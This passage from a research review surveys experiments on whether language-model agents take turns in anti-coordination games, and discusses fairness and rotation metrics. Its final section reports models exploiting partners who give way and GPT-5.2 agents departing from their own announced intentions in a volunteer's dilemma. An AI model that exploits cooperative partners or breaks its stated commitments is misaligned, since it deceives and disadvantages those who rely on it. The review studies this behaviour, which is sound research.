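| ABBAABBA | 0.68 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| AABABBBA | 0.68 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| AAAABBBB | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, agent A waits 0 minutes after each of its first three wins and 4 minutes after the fourth. Its average wait is 1 minute, the same as in strict alternation. The averages match because an agent's waits always add up to the number of rounds it did not win, and the number of waits is almost the same as the number of wins. The average wait therefore depends almost entirely on how often the agent wins rather than on when it wins.

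Papadopoulos and colleagues use ABBAABBA to show that the rhythm score can detect irregular turns. But the sequence scores lower because of how the waits at the two ends of a short record are counted, and the difference disappears as the record gets longer. The high rank correlations are still real, because agents that failed to rotate in those experiments also won alone too rarely, which a measure of frequency detects. Rotational Periodicity is thus a quick way to find groups in which some agents seldom win, but it cannot confirm a rotation. The longest wait is just as easy to compute and distinguishes the first schedule from the last.

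### Learners in the Battle of the Exes

The same problem affects earlier work on learning in pairs. In *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners*, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2019) trained pairs of Q-learners that remembered the previous round's outcome. When both players chose simultaneously, the learners could always reach turn-taking if they weighted the future heavily (a discount factor above 0.995) and played more than 100,000 rounds. The researchers estimate that people need about 25 rounds.

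The learners improved when they were penalized for falling behind. In one version, if an agent had earned less than its partner over the last two rounds, the program subtracted half the difference from its reward. With payoffs of 2 and 1, an agent that always took the worse role would have earned 2 over two rounds and its partner 4, so the program would cut its reward from 1 to 0. Agents that alternate earn the same over any two rounds, so they lose nothing. With this penalty, average fairness came close to 1 within 10,000 rounds.

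Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla inferred turn-taking from that fairness score. This is reasonably safe for settled learners, because an agent that remembers only one outcome cannot keep the better role for a hundred rounds and then hand it over. But they set fairness to 1 whenever neither player ever got the better reward, so a pair that collided in every round would count as perfectly fair. They report that some pairs may have ended up colliding forever.

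Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions*, gave simulated robots a learning layer that chose a target at the start of each round based on the last outcome, and a built-in reflex that steered them away from each other. The version published in 2020 compares the robots with the people in Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment over the same number of rounds. When the robots could change course, their efficiency was 0.86 to 0.88 and their fairness 0.68 to 0.69, almost the same as for people. Their efficiency fell to about 0.45 when they had to commit to a target at the start, compared with 0.7 for people.

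The robots were as fair as people but less regular. Their surprisal, which is lower for more regular play, was 1.09 to 1.17 when they could change course, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for people. Robots with only the reflex could not learn any convention. They had the highest fairness, at 0.71 to 0.74, but collided so often that their efficiency was only about 0.5.

Low surprisal does not identify turn-taking either, because a monopoly is as predictable as a rotation. Freire and colleagues show that surprisal dropped both for a pair of robots that came to alternate and for a pair in which one robot always got the better reward. Surprisal also depends on whether the researcher records which location each player chose or who got the better reward. Hawkins and Goldstone note that if the better reward moves at random between locations, players who take turns look random in the first record, and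 players who each keep to one location look random in the second. They therefore calculated surprisal both ways and kept the lower value.

### Switching together or in turn

For pairs, a simpler test also looks at one player at a time. Lorè and colleagues' switch rate is the share of rounds, from the second onwards, in which a player changes their move. A player who ignores the past and is Tough with probability *p* in every round will switch with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. An average above one half over many games therefore shows that moves depend on earlier ones. A single short game is weaker evidence, but a player who chose each move by tossing a fair coin would switch at all nine opportunities in a ten-round game only about once in 512 games.

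Irregular play can also produce a high switch rate, so Lorè and colleagues add a second measure, period-two adherence. This is the share of moves, from the third round onwards, that match the move two rounds earlier and differ from the previous one. A player who strictly alternates scores 100% on both measures. A player who follows the Thue-Morse order (A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B), playing Tough on A's turns and Soft on B's, has a switch rate of 71% but a period-two adherence of 33%.

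Neither measure carries over directly to larger groups. In a perfect rotation of ten, each agent claims the resource once every ten rounds and so has a switch rate of 20%. Agents that each claimed at random with probability 1/10 would have a rate of 18%. Period-two adherence is close to zero in the ten-agent rotation, because the cycle lasts ten rounds instead of two.

Even in pairs, switch rate and period-two adherence can both be 1 when coordination has failed completely. Suppose the two former partners from the Battle of the Exes both start at the better coffee shop and change shops every day. Each scores 1 on both measures, yet they meet every day and earn nothing. If one had started at the other shop, each would still score 1 on both measures, but they would be taking turns perfectly. In the Snowdrift game with light and heavy jobs, agents that switch in phase crash the machine every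 other round and average a payoff of 1.5 instead of 3. Lorè and colleagues found that most language-model pairs that alternated perfectly in this game were in phase.

Any test for rotation must therefore include the joint outcome of each round, and the choice of metric also matters. Two agents might both claim a processor slot in one round, both hold back in the next, and keep repeating this pattern, so that neither ever gets to use the slot. In every window of two rounds, both agents reach the slot once, so *f* and *τ* are both 2. Nobody stays away in one round and both do in the other, so *s* is also 2, and CALT is 1, the score for perfect alternation. Papadopoulos and colleagues designed CALT for a race in which somebody almost always reaches the jar, so rounds where everyone stays away are rare. EALT counts only rounds with a single winner, so it is 0 for these two agents.

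## Do pairs of language models find alternation on their own?

In the most detailed experiment so far, two of the four small language models tested switched actions almost every round. But most of their pairs switched at the same time, so they collided instead of taking turns. Some larger models can take different roles in a single round if the prompt distinguishes the two copies. No researcher appears to have measured how often the leading models of 2026 then swap those roles between rounds.

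### Switching without taking turns

Lorè and colleagues tested four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Each has 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of one of four games. The games were Snowdrift, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt (where the best outcome requires both players to take a risk) and Harmony (where one action is better whatever the other player does). The researchers presented each game in six ways, for example as a business rivalry or a friendship, and ran it with and without messages. One hundred pairs played each combination, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

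The results for Snowdrift, the only anti-coordination game of the four, were:

| Model | Switch rate, no messages | Switch rate, messages | Payoff per round, no messages | Payoff per round, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.5% | 12.6% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Granite | 98.5% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemma | 53.8% | 25.8% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Falcon | 42.5% | 30.3% | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Without messages, both agents switched at every opportunity in 583 of 600 Qwen pairs and 526 of 599 Granite pairs. Nearly all of these pairs would have taken turns perfectly if the two agents had been in antiphase, making opposite choices each round. But 88% of the Qwen pairs and 80% of the Granite pairs were in phase, with both agents making the same choice, so in the server version of the game they crashed the machine every other round. Only 69 Qwen pairs and 107 Granite pairs took turns throughout.

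A strong preference for one opening move is enough to produce this pattern. If each copy independently opens with a given action with probability *p*, their first moves differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If both then switch every round, they are in antiphase only if their first moves differed. To match the share of pairs in antiphase, *p* would have to be about 0.94 for Qwen and 0.89 for Granite. The prompts gave the two agents different names, which each copy could have used to work out who should start, but few pairs ended up in antiphase.

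The agents were probably not trying to take turns. Qwen agents also switched 99.8% of the time in Harmony, where two agents that keep to the better action each earn 5 per round, but the Qwen pairs averaged 2.4. Lorè and colleagues also rule out that the agents were copying each other's last move. Two copiers that open with the same action keep repeating it, and two that open with different actions swap them every round, so copying can't lead two agents to play the same action and switch together.

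Lorè and colleagues suggest instead that the models may avoid repeating their last letter. They did not test this by changing how the prompt presents past rounds. The actions were always called A and B, in that order, and the models had to answer with a single letter. A different prompt format might therefore greatly change how often the models switch.

The experiment also gave the models no reason to take turns, because alternating yielded the same payoff as always submitting light jobs. The in-phase pairs did fail to coordinate, but a pair that settled on light jobs lost nothing by not alternating. A fair test of turn-taking would need a larger payoff for the heavy job.

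### What the messages changed

In half of the games, each agent sent one short sentence before every move, and neither saw the other's message until both had written theirs. Across all four games, these messages cut the average switch rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. The reduction was statistically significant in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and framing. Switching rose significantly in five, all with Falcon or Gemma in games about friends or colleagues.

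Exchanging messages moved the agents towards a constant action and away from taking turns. In Snowdrift, the share of rounds in which both agents submitted light jobs rose from 48% to 75%. The share in which they submitted different jobs, as they must when taking turns, fell from 27% to 18%. In contrast, nearly all of the human pairs studied by Sibly and colleagues took turns once they could exchange messages. But those people earned more by alternating than by any constant pattern, and they could agree on an order. The models were instructed not to discuss their actions or strategy, which ruled out messages such as "you go first".

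Further tests suggest that messages steadied the models' play more than they helped the models reach an agreement. Lorè and colleagues took past games, changed only the latest message and recalculated the probability of each action. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected switch rate by 13 percentage points compared with no message, and an unrelated text about the colour of the sky and grass lowered it by 7 points. The latest message had little or no effect on the other three models, so their steadier play must have come largely from other sources, such as earlier messages or what they had written themselves.

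In another test, the researchers had Qwen play the Prisoner's Dilemma with messages and compared its internal activity after messages about mutual benefit with its activity after messages about putting one's own score first. Then, each time the model chose an action, they removed the component that separated the two. Removing it in one of the later layers raised the switch rate from 6% to 70%, and the model was still confident in each choice. This fits the idea that regular switching is Qwen's default and that messages suppress it. However, the researchers did not check whether removing a random component would have a similar effect.

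### Why copies of one model collide

Two copies of a model that receive the same prompt have the same probability of choosing each action. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) illustrates the problem with the XOR game, in which two players each get 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. If both copies choose the first action with probability *p*, they succeed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*):

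| Chance that each copy chooses the first action | Chance that their actions differ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

In a single round, identical copies of a model can do no better than two people tossing coins. This may not matter much in a repeated game, because two coin-tossers take two rounds on average to make different moves and can alternate from then on. But if a model picks one move almost every time, two copies of it may go many rounds without making different moves.

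Some current models seem to favor whichever action is listed first. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When the payoffs gave the player who wants to match no reason to prefer either action, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the action listed first in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. If two copies of one of these models had the same habit in the XOR game and saw the actions in the same order, their choices would differ in only 3% to 6% of rounds.

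Foster also asked the models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, such as one quarter and three quarters. None did so reliably, even when shown a record of its earlier choices. Access to a random-number generator improved the results sharply. A pair of agents with such a tool could choose at random who goes first, while a pair that relies on its own text generation may hardly be randomising at all.

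### Did "Player 1" and "Player 2" break the tie?

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models to see how two copies of the same model coordinate in a single round with no messages and no history. They told each copy that its counterpart was the same model and had it give a probability for each of its actions. They used these probabilities to calculate the pair's expected total payoff. They scored this total 1 if it was the best possible, −1 if it was the worst, and 0 if it equalled the total at the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy.

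Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, both hosted by their developers, beat this equilibrium benchmark in nearly all games. Gemini reached the best total in five of the seven game types, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. Several small models did very badly in anti-coordination, with Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B all scoring below −0.5 despite positive scores in games that reward matching. Size did not predict success among the open-weight models.

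In the XOR game, for example, the best total is 2, the worst is 0, and two coin-tossers average 1, which is the equilibrium benchmark. Two copies that share *p* therefore score 4*p*(1 − *p*) − 1. They score −0.5 if each chooses the same favourite action about 85% of the time, and they never score above 0. The numbers change when there are more actions or the payoffs are uneven, but copies with identical probabilities still cannot score close to 1 in a game that requires them to differ.

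The high scores therefore imply that the two copies saw different prompts. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the small models' failures to the lack of a player index that could break the tie. Yet they describe querying the two copies "as Players 1 and 2". If the prompts included those labels, each copy could have reasoned that Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 the second. The layout of the payoff table could also have broken the tie if it showed each copy which payoffs were its own. The paper does not include the prompts, so it is unclear which clue the models used.

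On this reading, the hosted models showed that they could use an arbitrary difference between players to divide roles, but not that they could break a tie without one. The small models probably had the same information and failed to use it. Being able to use such a difference would help with turn-taking, since two agents that know who is Player 1 can start alternating in the first round.

The Battle of the Sexes was harder, even for GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored between 0.47 and 0.60. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, so its copies must have chosen different events almost every time. Both copies could have coordinated by choosing the event listed first in the prompt, but one of them would have given up its favourite.

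Sinishaw and colleagues also ran team games with four to six agents, but left out the hosted models because of the cost. In congestion games with two actions, Gemma 4 e4B and DeepSeek-R1 14B scored about 0.5, while eight of the other nine models scored below 0. With three actions, those two models also scored slightly below 0. So a model that does well in pairs may not do well in larger groups. Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models in teams, was among the worst in the two-player Battle of the Sexes.

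### Roles, temperature and predicting the partner

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of breaking the tie. In their DivvyBench test, two copies of a model have ten steps to collect eight targets. Both choose a target at the same time, without exchanging messages. In the competitive version, an agent gets a target only if the other agent chose a different one, and in the cooperative version both must choose the same target. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at a temperature of 0.7.

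Labeling one agent Leader and the other Follower did not help by itself. With an ordinary prompt and a temperature of 0, the copies never completed the competitive version of the tabletop scenario, with or without the labels. Both picked the same target, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. At a temperature of 0.7, copies with the labels completed 41% of competitive episodes across all scenarios.

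The labels became useful once the prompt told the agents how to use them. Yuan and colleagues wrote a set of instructions, also called Theory of Scene, that asks each agent to work out from the shared situation whether the targets have to be divided, and then to take the part that belongs to its role. The next table shows the share of competitive episodes completed with these instructions:

| What distinguishes the agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
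|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| The names A0 and A1 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| The names Leader and Follower | 100% | 99% | 99% |

One arbitrary difference and a rule for using it are thus enough to avoid collisions, and a higher temperature is a poor substitute for either. Yuan and colleagues prove that two copies with identical probabilities choose different targets with probability at most 7/8 when there are eight to choose from. The chance that they finish in four steps without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%.

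That limit does not explain the failures. Two simple programs that each picked a remaining target at random would finish within the ten steps allowed about 98% of the time, but the copies with nothing to distinguish them finished only 11% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. As in Foster's experiment, the model's choices were far less random than the task required.

A preference for whatever comes first in a list probably explains much of this. When the researchers showed one agent the targets in reverse order, the success rate with the ordinary prompt rose from 41% to 95% in the competitive version and fell from 97% to 0% in the cooperative version. Each agent still picked the target that stood out in its own list, but these were now different targets, so the changes in success rate don't mean the agents had become better or worse at coordinating.

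Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice and respond to it raised the success rate in the competitive version to 73%. But the predictions were right only about 30% of the time in that version, compared with more than 90% in the cooperative version, where the agents mostly succeeded without them. It is hard for an agent to predict a copy of itself, because if each expects the other to take the red target, both take the blue one and both predictions are wrong.

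Knowing that the partner is a copy can even make coordination worse. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which it is. The first player can pay to reveal the animal or signal for free with a lamp, but the players have no agreed meaning for the lit lamp. GPT-5.2 paid to reveal the animal about 75% of the time. When the prompt added that its partner was the same model, it paid only 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the lamp whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. The model behaved as if both copies would find the same signal natural.

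Hayler and colleagues propose instructions that warn agents against arbitrary conventions, including any assignment of roles that could just as well be reversed. The instructions made agents choose the safe option in the lamp game. But turn-taking requires such a convention, because either player could go first, and the researchers found that the instructions also kept agents from forming conventions during play. In the competitive version of DivvyBench, agents with these instructions succeeded 57% of the time, somewhat more often than with the ordinary prompt but far less often than with Theory of Scene.

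### Noticing the loop

An agent that can read its own history could also notice that it keeps colliding and try something else. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed three, five or eleven agents in a ring and had each choose one of two colours, aiming to differ from its neighbours. If all the agents have the same colour and all switch, they still clash, like two agents alternating in phase. Because the number of agents is odd, at least one pair of neighbours always clashes. Each agent saw its own and its neighbours' past colours and could write private notes, which the program added to its next prompt.

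In the table, 100% means that a group had the fewest possible clashes throughout the 15 steps, and 0% means no improvement on the start:

| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Random choice | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| Simple program that updates its colour 30% of the time | 75% | 80% | 83% |

The reasoning model o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, escaped the loops. Agents running o3 first noted rules such as choosing a colour their neighbours were not using. After several failed switches, some added a rule to wait one turn and see whether the neighbours would resolve the clash. In one ring of five, three agents waited while the other two kept switching, which broke the symmetry. Once o3 agents had reached a good arrangement, they almost never made it worse, whereas agents choosing at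 random often did. But a program with a fixed probability of updating had fewer clashes overall.

GPT-4.1 Nano had the same history and notes but remained stuck, so memory alone was not enough. o3-mini also remained stuck until Parsaee and colleagues gave it notes from a successful o3 run, after which it escaped in two of three trials. The smaller model could apply a tie-breaking rule that it had not found itself. Because every language model had both the history and the notes, the experiment cannot show how much either contributed.

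Parsaee and colleagues also ran a few trials with newer models on the ring of three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all reached the best arrangement. One GPT-5.1 agent wrote a rule that when all the agents have the same colour, the one with the smallest identification number switches and the others stay. The rule needs no randomness, and two agents could also use it to decide who takes the better role first.

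However, agents in LoopBench and DivvyBench only have to break the symmetry. Neither test has a better and a worse role, so the agents have no reason to swap later. Two agents could do well on both tests and still leave one with the worse role in every round of the Battle of the Sexes.

### Newer models in repeated play

Researchers have run repeated anti-coordination games with more recent models, but their reported results don't show whether the models took turns. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including the Battle of the Sexes and Chicken. The measures listed for the Battle of the Sexes are how often the players coordinated and how often a player got its preferred option. Like other totals, these can be the same whether the players alternated every round or swapped once halfway through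 the game.

The most capable models in that study, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against programs with fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and program. They never had to solve the symmetry problem, because their opponents were not reasoning in the same way. The other 16 models, most of them cheaper versions, played against copies of themselves and against one another, with five trials for each combination.

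*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) used the same Snowdrift payoffs as Lorè and colleagues, so alternating again had no advantage over the compromise. Pairs of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large or DeepSeek-V3 agents played ten rounds, and the prompts gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish personality. In the last round, GPT-4o pairs with at least one selfish agent chose the cooperative action, which corresponds to the light job, about 42% to 51% of the time. Turn-taking would produce such a rate, but so would coin tosses, a monopoly, or two agents switching jobs at the same time. Two selfish Mistral Large agents always chose the heavy job in the last round, even when they could exchange messages, so they got nothing.

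*When Agents Lie* (2026) reports average payoffs for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in repeated versions of the El Farol game and the volunteer's dilemma, but these averages leave the same gap. There is some direct evidence for an older model, GPT-4. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), summarising an experiment by Akata and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round of the Battle of the Sexes.

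Affonso has published all the round-by-round decisions, so other researchers could check, without running new games, how often the 16 models that played copies of themselves took turns. For the more capable models, they would first have to run games between copies of the same model, with payoffs that make alternating worthwhile.

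## Do language models keep to a rotation, and can they exploit a partner who does?

GPT-4 did not keep to a rotation with a partner that alternated, although it could predict the partner's next move. In a 2026 experiment, copies of a smaller model followed a schedule of turns almost perfectly, but only when the prompt described the schedule and ordinary code did the planning. Most evidence on exploitation comes from other games, in which some models take advantage of partners who keep cooperating. No study appears to have tested whether a model in an established rotation would start taking its partner's turns.

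### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four other models that are now several generations old, so their results don't describe current models. In one pairing, GPT-4 played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes with a simple program that alternated between football and ballet, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so their choices matched in only five rounds.

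GPT-4 still did not alternate when the researchers reordered and renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, or presented the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. When they gradually changed the payoffs so that the other option favoured GPT-4, it switched to that option and kept choosing it.

GPT-4 could nevertheless predict its partner's moves. When the researchers asked it during the game what its partner would do next, it answered correctly from round 5 onwards. When they showed it the same history as a game between two other players, it was right from round 3. A correct prediction is enough to choose the better move in this game, because going to ballet with the partner earns 7 and going to football alone earns nothing. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, a 2026 paper, describes failures of this kind as broken links between observations, beliefs and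 actions.

Akata and colleagues repaired the link with a method they call social chain-of-thought. In each round, GPT-4 first predicts the partner's move. A second prompt then includes that prediction and asks for GPT-4's own choice. With this method GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5. As player 1, it met the alternating program in eight rounds and chose its own favourite in seven, so it missed two of the partner's turns and got everything else right. The points follow from those figures:

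| GPT-4's play over ten rounds | Rounds together | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always its favourite | 5 | 50 | 35 |
| Predicting first | 8 | 71 | 65 |
| Matching every turn | 10 | 85 | 85 |

The improvement did not extend to both roles. As player 2, GPT-4 appears to have coordinated with the program in only three rounds when it predicted first, compared with five when it did not predict.

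Predicting first also did not lead GPT-4 to start a rotation. The next table shows what happened when versions of GPT-4 played each other:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Rounds together | Rounds in which player 1 chose its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 6 | 4 |
| Plain | Predicting first | 10 | 10 |
| Predicting first | Plain | 9 | 1 |
| Predicting first | Predicting first | 10 | 10 |

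When two copies of a model each predicted the other's move before choosing their own, they coordinated every time, but always on player 1's preferred option. This is full efficiency and zero fairness by the measures used for human pairs. A model that responds to its prediction will follow whatever pattern it predicts, including one that always favours the same player.

As player 1, plain GPT-4 gave way in six of ten rounds to a program that always chose ballet, so the later summary that GPT-4 chose its favourite in every round is true of its games with the alternating program but not of all its games. Each figure seems to come from a single ten-round game at a temperature of 0, so the tables show that these behaviours can occur but not how often.

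### People playing with GPT-4

Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-4. They told participants that each partner might be a person or an artificial agent. GPT-4 chose its moves directly in one group, while in the other it predicted the participant's move before choosing its own.

In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored more and coordinated more often with the version that predicted first. The Bayes factors were about 81 for scores and 13 for coordination, meaning the data were that many times more probable if there was a difference than if there was none. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly and scores did not change. People were also more likely to believe that the version that predicted first was human.

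Higher average scores and coordination rates do not show that people and GPT-4 took turns. Some people may instead have got their favourite option more often, because GPT-4 gave way quickly to a stubborn partner when it predicted that partner's move before choosing its own. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the order of play within each game.

### Following a schedule from the prompt

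More recently, Kang (2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen 3.5-27B in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. Two copies of the model played each game for at least 200 rounds, then continued to each further round with probability 0.75. Kang ran each combination of game and method 20 times and scored the copies on rounds 190 to 200.

In the main experiment, the prompt described a cooperative pattern of play and said to expect the partner to follow it. Kang lists two cooperative patterns for the Battle of the Sexes, always going to the same event or going to one event in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, but does not say which the prompt described. Kang also used a promotions game, adapted from a 1990 model by Lal, in which the prompt described two brands taking turns to cut their prices. The brand running the promotion earns 4 and the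 one charging its regular price earns −1, so each averages 1.5 when they alternate. If both run promotions, both earn 0.

Kang compared three methods. In the first, the model answered directly, with its built-in reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the partner's next move and then chose its own, as in social chain-of-thought. The third method worked as follows in every round:

1. The model read the rules, the full history and a menu of possible strategies, such as "always football" or "football, ballet, football, ballet".
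2. It returned one label from the menu as its guess at the partner's strategy.
3. Ordinary code assumed that the guess was right and simulated future rounds for each strategy the player could use itself.
4. The code added up the payoffs, giving later rounds less weight, and selected the strategy with the highest total.
5. The code played that strategy's move for the current round, and the process began again in the next one.

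Suppose that player 1 has labelled its partner "football, ballet, football, ballet" and that football is due next. Ignoring the lower weight on later rounds, the simulation would give player 1 these averages:

| Player 1's strategy | Average per round |
|---|---|
| Football, ballet, football, ballet | 8.5 |
| Always football | 5 |
| Always ballet | 3.5 |
| Ballet, football, ballet, football | 0 |

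The code therefore selects alternation. The model's only contribution is the label, and the prompt has already named the label to expect.

The next table shows how often play in the late rounds matched the pattern in the prompt. In the last two columns, the prompt left out the payoffs, and each player had to learn its own payoffs from noisy results.

| Method | Battle of the Sexes | Promotions | Battle of the Sexes, payoffs unknown | Promotions, payoffs unknown |
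|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Predict, then act | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Infer the strategy and simulate | 100% | 100% | 78.6% | 75.9% |

Kang attributes the failures to short-sightedness, and this explanation works for promotions. A brand that expects its rival to run a promotion earns −1 by keeping its regular price and 0 by running a promotion too, so a model that maximizes only its current-round payoff will break the schedule.

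A failure to look ahead does not explain the results in the Battle of the Sexes. The best move in any single round is to go where the partner is going, so a model that predicted its partner would follow either pattern would have followed it too, even without looking ahead. Kang's calculation confirms that neither pattern requires any concern for the future. The models must have predicted badly or failed to act on their predictions.

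If the prompt described always going to one event, pairs could have scored zero simply by settling on the other event. The zeros are harder to explain if the prompt described taking turns. Rounds 190 to 200 include five odd rounds and six even ones, so a pair that always went to the same event would have matched the schedule about half the time. To score zero, partners would have had to miss each other or meet at the wrong event in every one of those rounds.

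Because of this uncertainty, the promotions game is the firmer evidence on turn-taking. Its prompt certainly described turns, and pairs using the third method followed them in every late round when they knew the payoffs.

Even the perfect scores show only that the pairs could follow a pattern given in the prompt. The human pairs who learned to alternate had to think of the pattern, guess that their partner might accept it and settle who went first. With Kang's prompt, the models in the promotions game didn't have to do any of this. When Kang instead counted any equilibrium as a success, all three methods scored 100% in the Battle of the Sexes, but a pair could earn that score by always going to one player's favourite.

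Kang also proves that agents using the third method eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This holds if the menu includes the partner's true strategy and play gives the agents enough evidence to identify that strategy or another that calls for the same response. The proof does not show that the agents will take turns, since turn-taking is one of many equilibria in the Battle of the Sexes.

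Both players in these tests were also copies of the same model using the same method, so success may not carry over to mixed pairs. In the lamp game described earlier, Hayler and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro always used the lit lamp to mean "cat". This worked when it played with itself but worked poorly with other agents.

### When insisting pays

A player in a rotation might try to get more than half of the better turns by insisting on its favourite every round. Whether this pays depends on how the partner responds. With payoffs of 10 and 7, taking turns earns each player 8.5 per round. The possible results of insisting are:

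| Partner's response | Insisting player, per round | Partner, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps alternating | 5 | 3.5 |
| Gives in | 10 | 7 |
| Insists on its own favourite too | 0 | 0 |

While the partner keeps alternating, a player who insists loses 3.5 points per round compared with taking turns. Once the partner gives in, the player gains 1.5 points per round. Insisting therefore comes out ahead only if the partner gives in for more than 7/3 (3.5/1.5) times as many rounds as it kept alternating. If the partner alternates for six rounds before giving in, the player loses 21 points and needs 14 rounds to recover them.

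Taking turns throughout a ten-round game earns a player 85 points. A player who refuses to take turns has little time to recover the points lost before its partner gives in. It ends with 90 points if the partner gives in after two rounds, 80 if the partner holds out for four, and 50 if the partner never gives in. GPT-4 earned 50 against the alternating program, so its stubbornness hurt its partner without benefiting GPT-4.

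The partner faces the same trade-off. It earns 7 points per round by giving in. If it keeps alternating against an insisting player, it earns 3.5, a loss of 3.5 per round. If its resistance restores the turns, it earns 8.5, a gain of 1.5 per round. Resistance is therefore worthwhile only if the restored turns last more than 7/3 times as long as the resistance. The player who expects the other to give in first has reason to continue.

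In general, if the better role is worth *a* and the worse role *b*, the surrender has to last more than *b*/(*a* − *b*) times as long as the fight to make up for it. With payoffs of 16 and 1, this ratio is only 1/15, so a single round of surrender would make up for a fight of almost 15 rounds. When the roles are very unequal, a player loses little by insisting on the better one, but the partner loses just as little by resisting.

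These calculations apply to games in which a collision leaves both players with nothing. In the fishing game, two fishermen who both go to the good spot split its fish. In the high-conflict version, a fisherman who always went there while the other alternated would average 90 points per round, instead of the 70 from taking turns. A partner that alternates whatever happens is therefore safe from a payoff-maximising player in the Battle of the Sexes but easy to exploit in the fishing game.

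### Do models take advantage of a partner who gives way?

In one of Akata and colleagues' results, a stubborn model clearly gained from a flexible one. Plain GPT-4 was player 2, and its partner was a GPT-4 that predicted before choosing. The partner chose its own favourite once and then ballet nine times. The figures match those against the program that always chose ballet, so plain GPT-4 evidently never gave way. It earned 90 points, 5 more than it would have by taking turns, and its partner earned 63. The prediction step that helped GPT-4 follow an alternating partner also made it give in to a stubborn one.

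A much older learning program had the same weakness. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* describes AIξ, which chooses moves by planning ahead, without a language model. It quickly adapted to a partner that alternated steadily. It also gave way to a stubborn partner that cooperated only after AIξ had defected three times in a row, leaving that partner the better role. When two copies of AIξ played each other, the one that planned further ahead dominated.

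Neither case shows that a model planned to exploit anyone. Plain GPT-4 also insisted when doing so lost it points. Better evidence of deliberate exploitation comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and cooperate in all other rounds. GPT-4 then defected throughout, earning 10 points instead of 8 each time the partner cooperated. But it had also been told when the game would end, and standard theory predicts constant defection in that case.

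*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's reasoning sentence by sentence in a game with no known end. In one example, the probability that the model will defect rises sharply once it becomes confident that its partner always cooperates. In a game like the fishing game, the same reasoning could lead a model to take its partner's turns as well as its own if the partner always alternates. In the Battle of the Sexes, it should lead the model to alternate too, because no other reply to that partner earns more.

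Slow responses can also lead to exploitation. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had language-model agents play a continuous version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent's actions reached the other late. As the delay grew, the agents began to exploit slower responses without being instructed to. With very long delays, cycles of exploitation became less common and cooperation recovered. The experiment did not include turns, but a rotation on a shared server could have a similar problem if one agent can claim several slots before the other reacts.

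The volunteer's dilemma is closer to a rotation, because a group can take turns doing the task. In *When Agents Lie*, groups of five agents announced their intentions before each of ten rounds. GPT-5.2 agents departed from their announcements in 10% of cases in the first round and in 33% to 38% by the fifth. The researchers suggest that the model learned to leave the task to others as they proved willing to volunteer. The rates are weak evidence for this, because they also count agents that said they would not volunteer and then did. Only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's departures matched a plan it had written beforehand, so most were not planned deceptions.

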